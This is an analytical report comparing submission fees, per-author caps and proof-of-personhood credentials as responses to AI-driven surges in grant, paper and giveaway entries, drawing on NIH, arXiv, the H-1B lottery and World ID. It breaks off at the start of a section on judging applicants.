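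A fee that shortens one journal's queue may not save reviewers any work, because an author who finds that journal too expensive can go straight to the next. If an author who would have tried three journals still tries three, but starts one place lower in the ranking, reviewers write as many reports as before. If the author skips the first journal and gives up after the other two, reviewers write a third fewer. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces reviewing work across the whole system only when authors stop submitting, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reviewers.

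There is a lot of such movement to discourage. If half of all rejected papers go on to another journal, with a limit of five journals per paper, each paper leads to 1.94 submissions on average. If every rejected paper goes on and none is accepted before the fifth journal, each leads to five. Nobody has tracked what happens to papers turned away by a fee. Journals that introduce one could find out by recording how many papers arrive before and after, and checking where the missing ones appear.

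The money could also buy more reviewing. If a journal passed all of it on to reviewers, each would receive

payment per review = f / (q × k),

where q is the share of submissions that go to review and k the number of reviews for each of those. With the median fee of $143, half the papers going to review and 2.5 reviews each, that comes to $114. Fourie found only ten journals that report paying reviewers in any form, and the posted fees can't show whether payment would persuade more people to review.

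Some journals reduce or waive their fees for authors with less money. In Fourie's data, 88 journals offer a waiver for authors in low-income countries and 18 have a student rate. He cites research by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, which found that fees in accounting and finance leave authors with fewer resources a narrower choice of journals. A waiver brings back some of these authors, but also some of the submissions the fee was meant to deter, so the journal may have to charge everyone else more.

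### Six applications a year

Unlike a fee, a cap doesn't exclude people who can't afford to enter. The NIH (2025) introduced a limit of six applications a year because, it said, AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. Each application needs critiques from three reviewers, so 40 applications require 120 critiques. The limit has applied since 25 September 2025 to each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Resubmissions count towards the six, but applications for most training grants and conference grants do not.

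The NIH limit on applications was looser at first because the first year's allowance covered deadlines over only seven and a half months, according to the University of California, San Francisco's guidance for its staff, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

The total number of NIH applications has kept growing despite the cap. The NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round, the first under the cap. By early September it had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before the deadlines for small businesses had passed, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half.

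NIH's cap of six applications affects very few people. In 2024, only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Suppose that, of every 1,000 applicants, those 13 sent ten each and the other 987 sent an average of 1.5. The cap would remove 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3%. If the 13 had sent twenty each, it would remove about 10%. A modest rise in applications from everyone else would cancel either reduction, and researchers have had good reason to send more since the number of NIH grant winners fell.

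The cap was never likely to bring down the number of submissions, but it does stop one person from taking up the time of 120 reviewers, and does so without inconveniencing 98.7% of applicants.

### Two papers a month

A cap limits how many entries each person can send, but the total can still rise if more people enter. On 1 October 2026, for example, arXiv limited each submitter, in every field, to two new submissions per calendar month, and kept an earlier rule that nobody may have more than three in progress at once. Submissions still rose by 4% that month, to about 42,000.

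October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. That is slower than arXiv's recent growth, so the cap may have prevented a larger rise, but one month of data is too little to tell, especially without knowing how much busier October usually is than September.

arXiv, whose moderators used to decide case by case whether to restrict an author, had reasons to expect more. Dietterich had blamed a small share of authors for much of the moderators' work, and Boboris reports a sharp rise in the number of submissions per author. But an author who goes from one paper a year to six has increased their output sixfold without coming anywhere near a limit of 24.

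Some evidence suggests that new authors matter at least as much. Fourie compares arXiv's economics section, which is open to outsiders, with the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which come only from its affiliates. In the year to June 2026, arXiv's economics papers increased by about a third, while the bureau's total was almost flat. The bureau's affiliates could use the same AI tools, but as established researchers they may have felt less need to write more, so the comparison doesn't show that arXiv's growth comes mainly from newcomers. If newcomers do account for most of the growth, a limit per person will do little to slow it.

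The cap is the latest of several restrictions. Gault (2026) lists three others from the previous twelve months:

- arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science.
- In January, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address used to be enough.
- In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

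The endorsement rule is the only one of these that directly limits the number of new authors, but it is also the hardest on capable outsiders who know nobody in the field. The cap applies equally to them and to famous professors. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

### A cap, a video and an audience

STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The programme committee (2026) said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

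The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions. By November 2026, the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665.

The cap could hardly have prevented this, since 333 people with five papers each could have produced the whole list. The video addresses the committee's worry more directly, because someone who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to explain it on camera, although a chatbot can write the script. But an hour of filming is little work for a chance at a leading conference. Publicity is a greater risk for established researchers, because colleagues will see what they sent, and almost no risk for a person without a reputation to lose. Submissions might have risen further without these rules, and the committee may still get what it wanted if the videos help reviewers choose.

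### Which gives reviewers better papers?

Lawford works out whether a fee or a cap would give reviewers better papers if they read the same number under either. He assumes that each author has ten finished papers, and that the value of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The cap allows two submissions per author.

Under the cap, everyone submits their best two. The best of ten such numbers averages 10/11, or 0.909, and the second best averages 9/11, or 0.818. The papers that reviewers read therefore have an average quality of 0.864. In general, with M papers and K submissions allowed, the average is

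1 − (K + 1) / (2 × (M + 1)).

To produce the same workload as the cap, a fee has to make authors hold back eight papers in ten. If the fee deters everyone equally, they all submit only the papers worth more than 0.8, which average 0.900. The fee selects better papers than the cap because some authors happen to have more good papers than others. About a third have three or more papers above 0.8, and about a tenth have none. With a fee, the first group submits all its good papers and the second submits nothing. With the cap, the first group has to hold back good papers, while the second still submits two papers below 0.8.

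The fee loses this advantage if it deters some authors more than others. For example, half of them might hardly mind paying and submit everything above 0.65, which comes to 3.5 papers each with an average quality of 0.825. The other half might submit only papers above 0.95, or one paper for every two authors, with an average quality of 0.975. Reviewers would still read two papers per author, but the average quality would be 0.844, lower than under the cap. They would spend most of their time on papers from authors who can easily pay, including those authors' third- and fourth-best work.

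Lawford finds that the cap becomes the better choice once authors' sensitivity to the fee has a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 15%. With two groups of equal size, that means one group is about 36% more sensitive to the fee than the other. The real difference is surely larger between an author who pays $143 out of a student income and one whose department covers it.

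However, the result depends on who the less sensitive authors are. If they also tend to write better papers, the fee directs reviewers' time to better work. In the example with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.95, the fee would again be the better option if their papers were better by slightly more than 0.05 on average, but not if these authors were merely richer.

### More papers favour the cap

AI gives authors more papers to choose from. If each author has twenty instead of ten, the best two average 0.929 in quality instead of 0.864, and reviewers do no extra work because each author still submits only two. This assumes that the additional papers are as good as the others. If they are all worthless, authors won't submit them, and the submissions will be the same as before.

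As papers multiply, a fee has to rise to keep the workload constant. In an example from Lawford's appendix, the fee weighs 50% more heavily on half of the authors. With ten papers each, those authors still submit a few, but with twelve the fee is so high that they submit nothing. Average quality is then 0.833, compared with 0.885 under a cap. As the number of papers grows further, the difference in quality shrinks towards zero, but the same authors remain shut out. Their complete exclusion depends on the assumption that no paper can be worth more than 1. Without that limit, they would occasionally write a paper good enough to justify the fee.

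The comparison leaves out what the organiser does with the money, and it holds the number of authors fixed. It also assumes that authors can rank their own papers correctly. Authors in the survey were far too optimistic about their chances, but they might still have known which of their papers was best. Lawford cites a study of ICML, another large AI conference, in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. A cap only requires authors to rank their papers, while a fee also requires them to judge whether each paper is worth the price. If some authors are more overconfident than others, the fee deters them less, just as it would if it were a smaller burden on them.

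In the model, authors also choose among all their papers at once. This fits a yearly limit much better than arXiv's monthly one. Someone who finishes two papers a month never has to choose between them, and someone who finishes three in October can post the third in November. arXiv's limit therefore spreads out prolific authors' submissions more than it makes them select. It should still encourage some selection, because a rejected paper uses up one of the month's two places, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

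IJCAI-ECAI combines the two approaches. Everyone can submit one paper for free, and an author who has an unusually productive year can pay to submit more.

### Whose allowance does a joint paper use?

Most research papers have several authors, and caps differ in how they count them:

| Organiser | Limit | Who uses up an allowance |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | Only the person who submits |
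| NIH | 6 a year | Each principal investigator |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 in any 24 months | Each author |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, from 2027 | 3 a year, with no more than 2 desk rejections | Each listed author |
| STOC 2027 | 5 for the conference | Each author |

arXiv's rule is the easiest to get round. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors do the submitting. Five people who write everything together could post ten papers a month this way without breaking any rule. A dishonest author can go further and invent an identity with an allowance of its own.

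Counting every author closes the first gap but can also block co-authors who are under the limit themselves. Suppose a professor has written six papers, each with a different student, and all are suitable for the public administration journal. From January, the journal will consider only three papers a year with the professor's name on them. The other three students can wait, submit elsewhere or leave the professor off the paper.

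Zhong suspects that many teams will respond to author limits by leaving names off papers. At ICLR 2025, an AI conference that has since announced such limits for 2027, one person was listed on 42 submissions and the hundredth most frequent author on 14. But nobody was first author (usually the person who did most of the work) on more than seven, and the 25th most frequent first author had only four. A cap of five would therefore have affected more than a hundred people if it counted all authors, but fewer than 25 if it counted only first authors. Many people listed on a lot of papers probably played a minor part in most of them, and Zhong thinks they would sooner remove their names than see the papers held back, though he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for this.

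His argument is weaker for supervisors, who are normally listed last as authors in this field. The most frequent last author had 34 submissions. Someone who runs a laboratory can decide which of its papers to submit, so a cap might well lead them to hold some back.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced a yearly allowance for each author in July 2026, after its submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two. The allowance follows what the journal calls a generalised harmonic quota, which is designed for papers with several authors. Lawford thinks such rules may keep allowances scarce while discouraging collaboration less than counting each paper in full against every author's allowance would, but the journal's quota has been in place for less than a year.

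The public administration journal's limit on desk rejections deserves more attention than it has had. Each desk rejection counts against an author's future chances to submit, so the limit soon stops careless authors without penalizing careful ones or charging anyone a fee.

### A fee that authors earn

Zhong proposes a deposit of points instead of money, which authors would earn by reviewing other people's papers. He thinks that a monetary fee is either too low to deter anyone or too high for researchers without institutional support. A normal review might earn one point and an urgent review two, and each submission might require ten. Authors would get the points back if their paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt, and would lose them if all the reviewers rated it very low.

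The numbers are only illustrations, but with four reviewers per paper, a hopeless submission would use up four reviews, and its author would already have written ten. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference, reviewers agreed most reliably on clear rejections, so people who submit borderline papers would seldom lose their points by bad luck.

Newcomers have no points, so Zhong would give them a starting balance and refund a limited number of their first submissions in full. People could again gain from false identities, because each invented newcomer would get the same balance and refunds. Zhong would also ban the sale or transfer of points, because a market in them would turn the scheme back into a monetary fee.

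The larger problem is that AI can write both papers and reviews. ICML 2026 banned AI-written reviews for some papers and used hidden marks to catch them. It flagged about 1% of all reviews, and Zhong expects the method to catch fewer as reviewers learn about it. If a chatbot can produce ten passable reviews in an afternoon, a reviewer can earn ten points with an afternoon's work. Zhong would limit how many reviews each person could write for points and let other reviewers vote to deduct points for bad ones. Those reviewers would then have to read each other's reviews carefully enough to identify the bad ones.

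## How do bots win giveaways, and can proof of personhood stop them?

A prize draw picks winners at random, so an entrant can improve their odds by entering under many identities. This is a sybil attack, which Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) defines as "the forging of multiple identities". The paper is about networks in which many computers share work or storage, and one machine can pose as hundreds, but the definition also fits a person with hundreds of email addresses.

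Online votes and caps such as arXiv's two papers a month are open to the same attack, because they also depend on an accurate count of people.

### How many false entries are worth making?

Suppose N honest people enter a draw once each and an attacker adds k false entries. The attacker wins with chance

k / (N + k).

If the prize is worth V and each false identity costs c, the attacker's average profit is

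V × k / (N + k) − c × k.

Every new entry adds less than the one before, since it also competes with the attacker's own entries. Profit peaks where the next entry would earn exactly what it costs, at

k = √(V × N / c) − N,

or at zero if that is negative. For a $1,000 prize and 1,000 honest entrants, the results are:

| Cost of one identity | Most profitable number of false entries | Chance of winning | Average profit |
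|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 50 cents | 414 | 29% | $86 |
| 10 cents | 2,162 | 68% | $468 |
| 1 cent | 9,000 | 90% | $810 |

The attack is no longer profitable once an identity costs V/N, the value of the prize divided by the number of honest entrants, which here is $1. A popular giveaway with a small prize is therefore a poor target. With the same prize and 10,000 honest entrants, an attacker paying more than 10 cents per identity can't profit.

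If each false identity costs 10 cents, one attacker reduces each honest entrant's chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,160. If two attackers each choose their best response to the other, each submits about 2,430 entries, and the 1,000 honest people together win 17% of the time. If there were no limit on the number of attackers, false entries would keep arriving until the average entry was worth 10 cents. The draw would then have 10,000 entries, and honest people would win 10% of the time.

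*SecuritySnack*, a bulletin from the security firm DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop selling ready-made Gmail accounts from about $1.37. That is too expensive for a single draw of this kind, but using the same account in twenty draws cuts the cost to about 7 cents per draw, which makes the attack profitable again. An organiser who checks only for repeat entries within one draw would not notice the reuse.

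### Airdrops

Counts of false giveaway entries are scarce because shops have little reason to publish them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues write in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that bots often undermine offers limited to one per person, such as free trials, computing credits and products for beta testing, but they give no figures for these. Cryptocurrency projects leave a better record because their transactions are public.

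In an airdrop, a project gives tokens to people who have used its software. It usually identifies them only by their wallets, which are accounts that anyone can create for free. If the project divides a fixed pot equally among the wallets, an attacker with k wallets alongside N others gets k/(N + k) of the pot without needing luck. The main cost of each wallet is the fees for enough transactions to qualify.

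*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 193,701 wallet addresses, of which 23,240 (12%) belonged to sybil attackers, though a dataset built to test a detector may not reflect airdrops in general. The researchers, most of whom work at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, recorded when each wallet made its first transaction, first received money for fees, joined the airdrop and made its last transaction. Someone who runs hundreds of wallets tends to take these steps with all of them at similar times. The method also traces each wallet's transactions with other wallets, and those wallets' transactions in turn.

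Its precision (the share of flagged wallets that are sybils) and recall (the share of sybils it catches) both exceeded 0.9. If both were exactly 0.9, it would catch about 20,900 of the sybils, miss about 2,300 and wrongly flag about 2,300 wallets that belong to honest users.

Attackers can also hide the links between their wallets. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) explains that shared funding is a weaker clue when the money passes through an exchange or a program that pays many wallets at once. It proposes comparing pairs of wallets by their behaviour instead, which doesn't require a complete list of known attackers to learn from.

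Some projects may not want to catch all of these "farmers". *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) describes an argument by Yaish and colleagues that platforms can use them to attract real users, because a busy network is more appealing. A company that judges its giveaway by the number of entries has a similar reason not to screen them closely.

### The visa lottery that started counting people

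The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs, offers the best evidence on what happens when an organiser switches from counting entries to counting people. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Since 2020, employers have first registered each worker online, and the immigration agency USCIS has drawn at random when there were too many registrations. Registration used to cost $10 and required only basic information, and any number of employers could register the same worker. If each registration had a 25% chance of selection, a worker with four would have a 68% chance of being selected at least once.

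For the 2024 fiscal year, employers submitted 408,891 H-1B registrations for 96,000 workers, an average of more than four each. SHRM's *USCIS Receives Record Number of H-1B Registrations*, from an association of personnel managers, quotes USCIS as blaming "several dozen small technology companies" that colluded to improve their odds. Some of the workers presumably had more than one real job offer, so not every duplicate was part of such a scheme. The companies didn't have to invent people, because the rules gave the same person another chance with each registration.

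The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed those rules from March 2024. Each worker now enters the draw once, however many employers register them, and all of those employers may apply for the visa if the worker is selected. Every registration must include a passport or travel document, and no worker may be registered under more than one. The department had also proposed to stop related companies from registering the same person, but left that out for the time being, noting that extra registrations should no longer improve anyone's odds.

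H-1B registrations for people who had more than one fell by 88% the following year, to 47,314, according to *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations*, a summary of the official data by the law firm Constangy. Later figures come from the law firm Ogletree and from SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H1B Visa Cap*.

| Fiscal year | Registrations | Average per worker | New that year |
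|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 758,994 | 1.70 | |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 1.06 | One chance per person |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 1.01 | Registration fee up from $10 to $215 |
| 2027 | 211,600 | – | Draw weighted by wage; $100,000 fee on some petitions |

In 2024, about 446,000 people were registered, 350,103 of them once and 96,000 more than once. The 2025 average implies about 444,000 people. Registrations fell by 38% while the number of people hardly changed, as one would expect if the rule removed duplicates without reducing genuine demand. USCIS also credits its criminal investigations, and fear of prosecution may well have helped. But a company that gains nothing from a duplicate has little reason to file one, even if it expects not to be caught.

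The later drops in registrations have other causes. Removing every duplicate left in 2025 would have reduced registrations by only about 26,000, but they fell by 126,000 the next year. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* suggests that the higher registration fee made employers more selective.

The H-1B lottery no longer gives everyone the same chance. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker is entered between one and four times, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for that occupation and area. USCIS still groups registrations by person and uses the lowest wage level among them, so sham offers from extra companies can't improve a worker's odds. Commenters on the proposal warned that employers could list a remote job in a low-wage area, where an ordinary salary counts as a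 high one. The department replied that employers must use the lowest level among all the places where the person will work, and that it can reject petitions that misstate the location. To cheat now, an employer has to misrepresent the job, which is harder to check automatically than a passport number.

### What AI adds

Companies could flood the visa lottery without AI, and a simple script can run a thousand wallets. AI matters more when an organiser expects entrants to look or behave like people. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can write as if from personal experience, create faces and voices, and use websites much as a person does.

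It can also solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, such as reading distorted letters. This probably matters less than it sounds, because bots could already pay people a fraction of a cent per puzzle to solve them.

AI saves an attacker more when a giveaway asks for a filled-in profile, a photograph or a sentence about why the entrant wants the prize. Suppose someone paid $6 an hour needs five minutes for each of these entries. Each identity then costs 50 cents, and the most profitable number to make for the $1,000 draw is 414. If a chatbot cuts the cost to one cent, that number rises to 9,000. Because nobody will judge the answers, they only have to differ enough from one another to avoid suspicion. The fake applicants who sent The Markup nearly identical answers failed to do this, but a chatbot can easily vary the wording.

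Organisers can also look for unusual behaviour, such as hundreds of accounts that click through a form at the same speed. Adler and colleagues expected this to catch AI agents at first and to work less well as agents learned to imitate people.

### Phones, cards and passports

The most common check sends a code to the entrant's phone. This shows only that the entrant can receive messages at that number, and companies sell virtual numbers in bulk. A phone check therefore raises the cost of each false entry without limiting how many an attacker can make. If a number adds 90 cents to a 10-cent identity, false entries in the $1,000 draw would lose money on average. With a $10,000 prize and the same 1,000 entrants, the attacker would again make about 2,160 false entries. Requiring a payment card works similarly, since people can get virtual cards too, and it excludes anyone without a card.

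Asking for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, often with a matching selfie, makes the check harder to pass, but AI can fake both pictures. A shop that does this to give away one phone also ends up holding copies of 1,000 identity documents if 1,000 people enter.

A better arrangement would be to ask for proof of identity only after the draw, as the visa lottery does. Employers give a worker's passport details at registration, but submit evidence of the passport only with the petition, after the worker is selected. A giveaway could ask everyone for a name and date of birth, remove repeats, draw a winner, and ask only that person for proof, in person if the prize justifies it. If the winner can't provide it, the organiser draws again. Invented entrants could then never collect a prize or reduce honest entrants' chances of winning. An attacker would need real people who had agreed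 to let their names be used and to hand over the prize.

Checking winners' identities works in a prize draw because there are few winners. In an airdrop every wallet receives something, so the project would have to check every owner, and many of its users chose cryptocurrency partly to avoid giving their names.

### Can people vouch for each other?

Some designers would rather count people without relying on a government or company. Douceur proved that counting people this way is possible only under conditions he considers unrealistic for a large network. Without a trusted authority, an organiser can test each identity directly or accept identities vouched for by those it already trusts.

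In a direct test, each entrant must do something that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solve a hard puzzle within a minute. An attacker whose computers are 50 times as powerful as the weakest honest entrant's laptop can still pass as 50 people, and a harder puzzle would exclude that entrant before it excluded the attacker. The organiser must also test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can use the same computers for any number of identities, one after another.

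Vouching has a different weakness. If three accepted members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for a fourth, and then for as many more as the attacker likes.

Social-graph methods try to detect false accounts by examining the pattern of connections between accounts. An attacker can create any number of friendships among false accounts, but can link one to an honest person only if that person accepts. If only five friendships connect a group of 1,000 accounts to the rest of the network, software can treat the whole group as suspect. But a remote village that has just come online might look much the same. A chatbot that befriends strangers could also give the false accounts the outside links they lack.

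These systems have remained small. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of each applicant, had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an early review that classified 90 papers, found no general solution.

### Scanning everyone's eyes

World ID, the largest attempt to give each person one digital identity, identifies people by their irises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. To register, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras. According to World's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the person's eyes and face to confirm that they are a real human. It then turns the pictures into an iris code, checks that the iris isn't already registered, and sends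 the encrypted pictures to the person's phone.

World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks*. That was about one person in 800 worldwide, so a giveaway that required a World ID would have excluded nearly everyone. In October 2026 the company made its app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that full proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb.

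Companies have started to build proof of personhood into their services. World raised $52 million in a July 2026 sale of its cryptocurrency token to expand on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. The Zoom version, which lets people in a video call show that they are not deepfakes, became available to business customers in October. This is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because two of the first five partners had financial ties to World. Pantera Capital had led the July sale, and the crypto arm of Bain Capital had also bought the token, according to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*.

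### A credential without a name

Adler and colleagues propose a broader category, the personhood credential, which need not involve biometrics. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to trace what the person does with it or connect their activity on different sites.

These requirements seem to conflict, because an organiser has to recognise a second entry from somebody it can't identify. Cryptography makes this possible. In a giveaway, one version would work as follows:

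1. The person enrols with an issuer, for example by appearing in person or presenting a passport. The issuer checks that it has not enrolled them before, and their phone stores a secret number.
2. When they enter, the phone combines the secret with the name of the giveaway to produce a code. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
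3. If the same person tries again, the phone produces the same code, and the organiser rejects the entry. A different giveaway gets a different code, so the two organisers can't compare lists to follow anyone.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one can decide who counts as a person. If a draw accepted credentials from five issuers, someone could get one from each and enter five times. Against 1,000 honest entries, that person would have a 0.5% chance of winning, compared with the 68% chance from buying identities at 10 cents each.

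British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential when the proposal appeared. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether World ID meets their requirements, and they say they do not endorse it. Several of them worked at OpenAI, though, and they thank a member of Tools for Humanity for contributing ideas.

### Renting a human being

Even if AI cannot forge a proof-of-personhood credential, people may be able to buy one. In 2023, sellers in Cambodia offered iris scans for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, although nobody confirmed that the scans were genuine or worked. World denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. More recently, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT has accused the project of recruiting people in poor countries and allowing a black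 market in verified accounts, as EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports.

Buying credentials at $30 each would lose money on average in a single $1,000 draw with 1,000 honest entrants, but would be profitable in an airdrop worth $200 a wallet. Reusing credentials, like reusing email accounts, can also make them profitable. An attacker who spent about $24,800 on 826 credentials and entered them all in 100 of these $1,000 draws would win around $45,200 on average.

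World's main defense against the sale of identities is that a seller can return to an Orb, scan their eyes again and take the identity back, so the buyer may lose it at any time. The company also changed its sign-up process and introduced QR codes that keep changing. It acknowledged that these precautions do not give complete protection, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. Adler and colleagues recommend credentials that expire or that the holder must regularly renew.

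None of this stops someone from keeping their credential and approving an entry for someone else whenever a message arrives, in return for a small fee. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" that would do this on a large scale if a service didn't limit how often a credential could be used.

In draws, lenders usually get a bad deal. When an attacker rents 2,162 people at 10 cents each, each entry is worth about 32 cents on average, so the lenders would do better to enter for themselves. Renting therefore depends on people who haven't heard of the draw, or who prefer a certain 10 cents to a tiny chance of $1,000. There are plenty of both, but an attacker has to find and pay them one by one, which is much slower than generating email addresses.

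### Who gets left out, and who keeps the list

A sybil attack slightly lowers every honest entrant's chance of winning. Requiring a credential restores most people's chances but excludes anyone who doesn't have one. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep one. The visa lottery faced this problem on a small scale when the Department of Homeland Security planned to require a passport. The department agreed to accept other travel documents after people objected on behalf of refugees and the stateless.

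Organisers can reduce the effect by accepting several kinds of proof, but each additional kind gives people another way to enter twice. If the prize is cheap, tolerating some cheating may be the fairest choice.

Privacy depends on how a credential is used as well as on its mathematics. Websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask users to upload a passport to "renew" their credential. Biometric schemes add another risk, because people can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password. Chilean authorities have acted against World for collecting minors' data, and regulators elsewhere have blocked it. World also pays people in cryptocurrency to register. *Paying for Iris Scans*, by the American privacy group EPIC, objects to paying people for such data, partly on the grounds that most of them don't read privacy policies and couldn't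 understand them if they did.

Douceur's result means that any proof-of-personhood system requires trusting somebody. An issuer could create 10,000 credentials for people who don't exist and use them in every draw, vote or airdrop. The privacy that protects honest users would also hide this fraud, because organisers can't tell which credential was used for an entry. Outside auditors could inspect how the issuer enrols people, but a giveaway's organiser would have to trust the auditors. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from its opponents. The more services demand proof of personhood, the more a refusal or a mistaken ban would harm the person affected.

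### One person, any number of machines

Even a perfect credential would establish only that a distinct person is behind an entry, and that person may have had a chatbot produce all of it. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then hands it to an AI agent. They count linking agents to real people among the benefits of their proposal, and World already sells a way to do so. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that let a business verify both an agent and the human behind it.

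Proof of personhood is enough for draws and votes, because each person counts once, whatever software filled in the form. Bots also target public consultations, and sent nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator's 2017 consultation on internet rules. Proof of personhood would help an agency that wants to know how many people hold a view, but it would help much less if the agency is looking for the best argument.

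A proof-of-personhood credential would also make submission caps more effective, because authors could not invent colleagues to gain extra allowances. They could still take turns with real colleagues.

In a judged contest, the benefit of proof of personhood depends on how many unwanted entries come from the same people. A magazine that allowed one story per person would receive only ten of 500 generated stories if they came from ten spammers, but all 500 if they came from 500 people following the same video's instructions. *Clarkesworld*'s bans would be harder to evade, since a banned sender could not return under a new email address. But the magazine would have to ask every honest newcomer for a credential that most don't have, and Clarke would still need to work out who wrote each story.

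## What replaces the open written application, and who gains or loses?

When selectors can't tell who wrote an entry, or learn little from reading it, they can judge something other than the text or let fewer people enter. UKRI is trying both. It receives about 16,000 applications a year, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), and by 2031 it wants to cut the median time for deciding on researchers' own project ideas from 195 days to 90. In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to start in October, citing very high application numbers, low success rates and generative AI. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* gives the list:

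- limiting applications to busy calls, in partnership with universities ("demand management")
- spending money for government priorities on larger and longer grants
- letting the staff who run each call choose how to assess it
- checking applicants in person, for example by interview, before higher-risk awards
- having applicants review one another's proposals, which funders call distributed peer review
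- testing a first sorting by UKRI staff, who could desk-reject applications
- trialling scores that balance excellence against a call's strategic aims
- testing AI assessment, starting with past applications

UKRI has used some of these measures before and will only trial others, and it says no single measure suits every call. The AI test compares the software's results on old applications with the decisions UKRI made, so it can't reject live bids, which CRANE's software did.

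Other selectors have tried other substitutes, and each deals with different parts of the trouble:

| Substitute | Fewer entries to read? | Shows who is good? | Stops one person posing as many? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or live test | No | Yes | Mostly | Selectors' and candidates' time |
| Track record | Yes | Partly | Yes, if someone checks it | Newcomers have none |
| Referral or invitation | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Strangers can't enter |
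| Short entry window | Sometimes | No | No | Some people miss it |
| Nomination by institutions | For the funder | Partly | Yes | Institutions do the sorting |
| Review by fellow applicants | No, but adds readers | A little | No | Applicants' time |
| Partial lottery | No, but each needs less reading | No | No | Strong entries lose to weaker ones |
| Contest that welcomes machine entries | No | Only if a test can score them | No | Human work competes with machines |

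### Letting fewer people in

UWE Bristol's research office describes a continuing trend towards demand management, which limits how many applications each university may submit to a call. Suppose 100 universities each have 20 researchers who want to apply. With a limit of three, the funder reads 300 proposals instead of 2,000, but the universities have to choose among all 2,000. They may do it well, since they know their staff and can spot exaggerated expertise in a chatbot-written proposal. But the limit excludes a university's fourth-best proposal even if it is better than another university's best, and researchers without a university have nobody to nominate them.

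Trattner and LaRosa (2026) point out in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that a university under pressure to raise its grant income has a reason to back the applications most likely to succeed. They give the example of a researcher who wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers. She may need a year to create the data that someone studying English already has, so the university could pass over her proposal before any funder sees it.

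Replacing open calls with invitations reduces the number of applications the most. The GC Gibson trust in Wales no longer takes online applications, and The Markup found its shortlisted candidates through its own outreach. A trustee who knows a charity can judge things that wouldn't show up on a form. But charities the trustees don't know lose any chance of funding, and Parker advises funders against going invitation-only. Referrals also need checking, since one of The Markup's most highly recommended candidates was not who they claimed to be.

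A short entry window may not limit the number of entries. *Uncanny* received 2,800 stories in two weeks, or 200 a day, while *Clarkesworld*, which is always open, averages about 40 a day after bans. A window does let editors plan their reading. Closing a call once it is full, as the GC Gibson trust did in 2025, is a worse idea because it rewards the fastest applicants, and chatbots help people apply faster.

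UKRI's plan for larger and longer grants would reduce applications because researchers would need new grants less often. A researcher who always needs one grant would have to win three-fifths as many if each lasted five years instead of three. However, a funder with the same budget could not make as many awards, which may leave newcomers with fewer small grants to start on.

### Judging the applicant instead of the text

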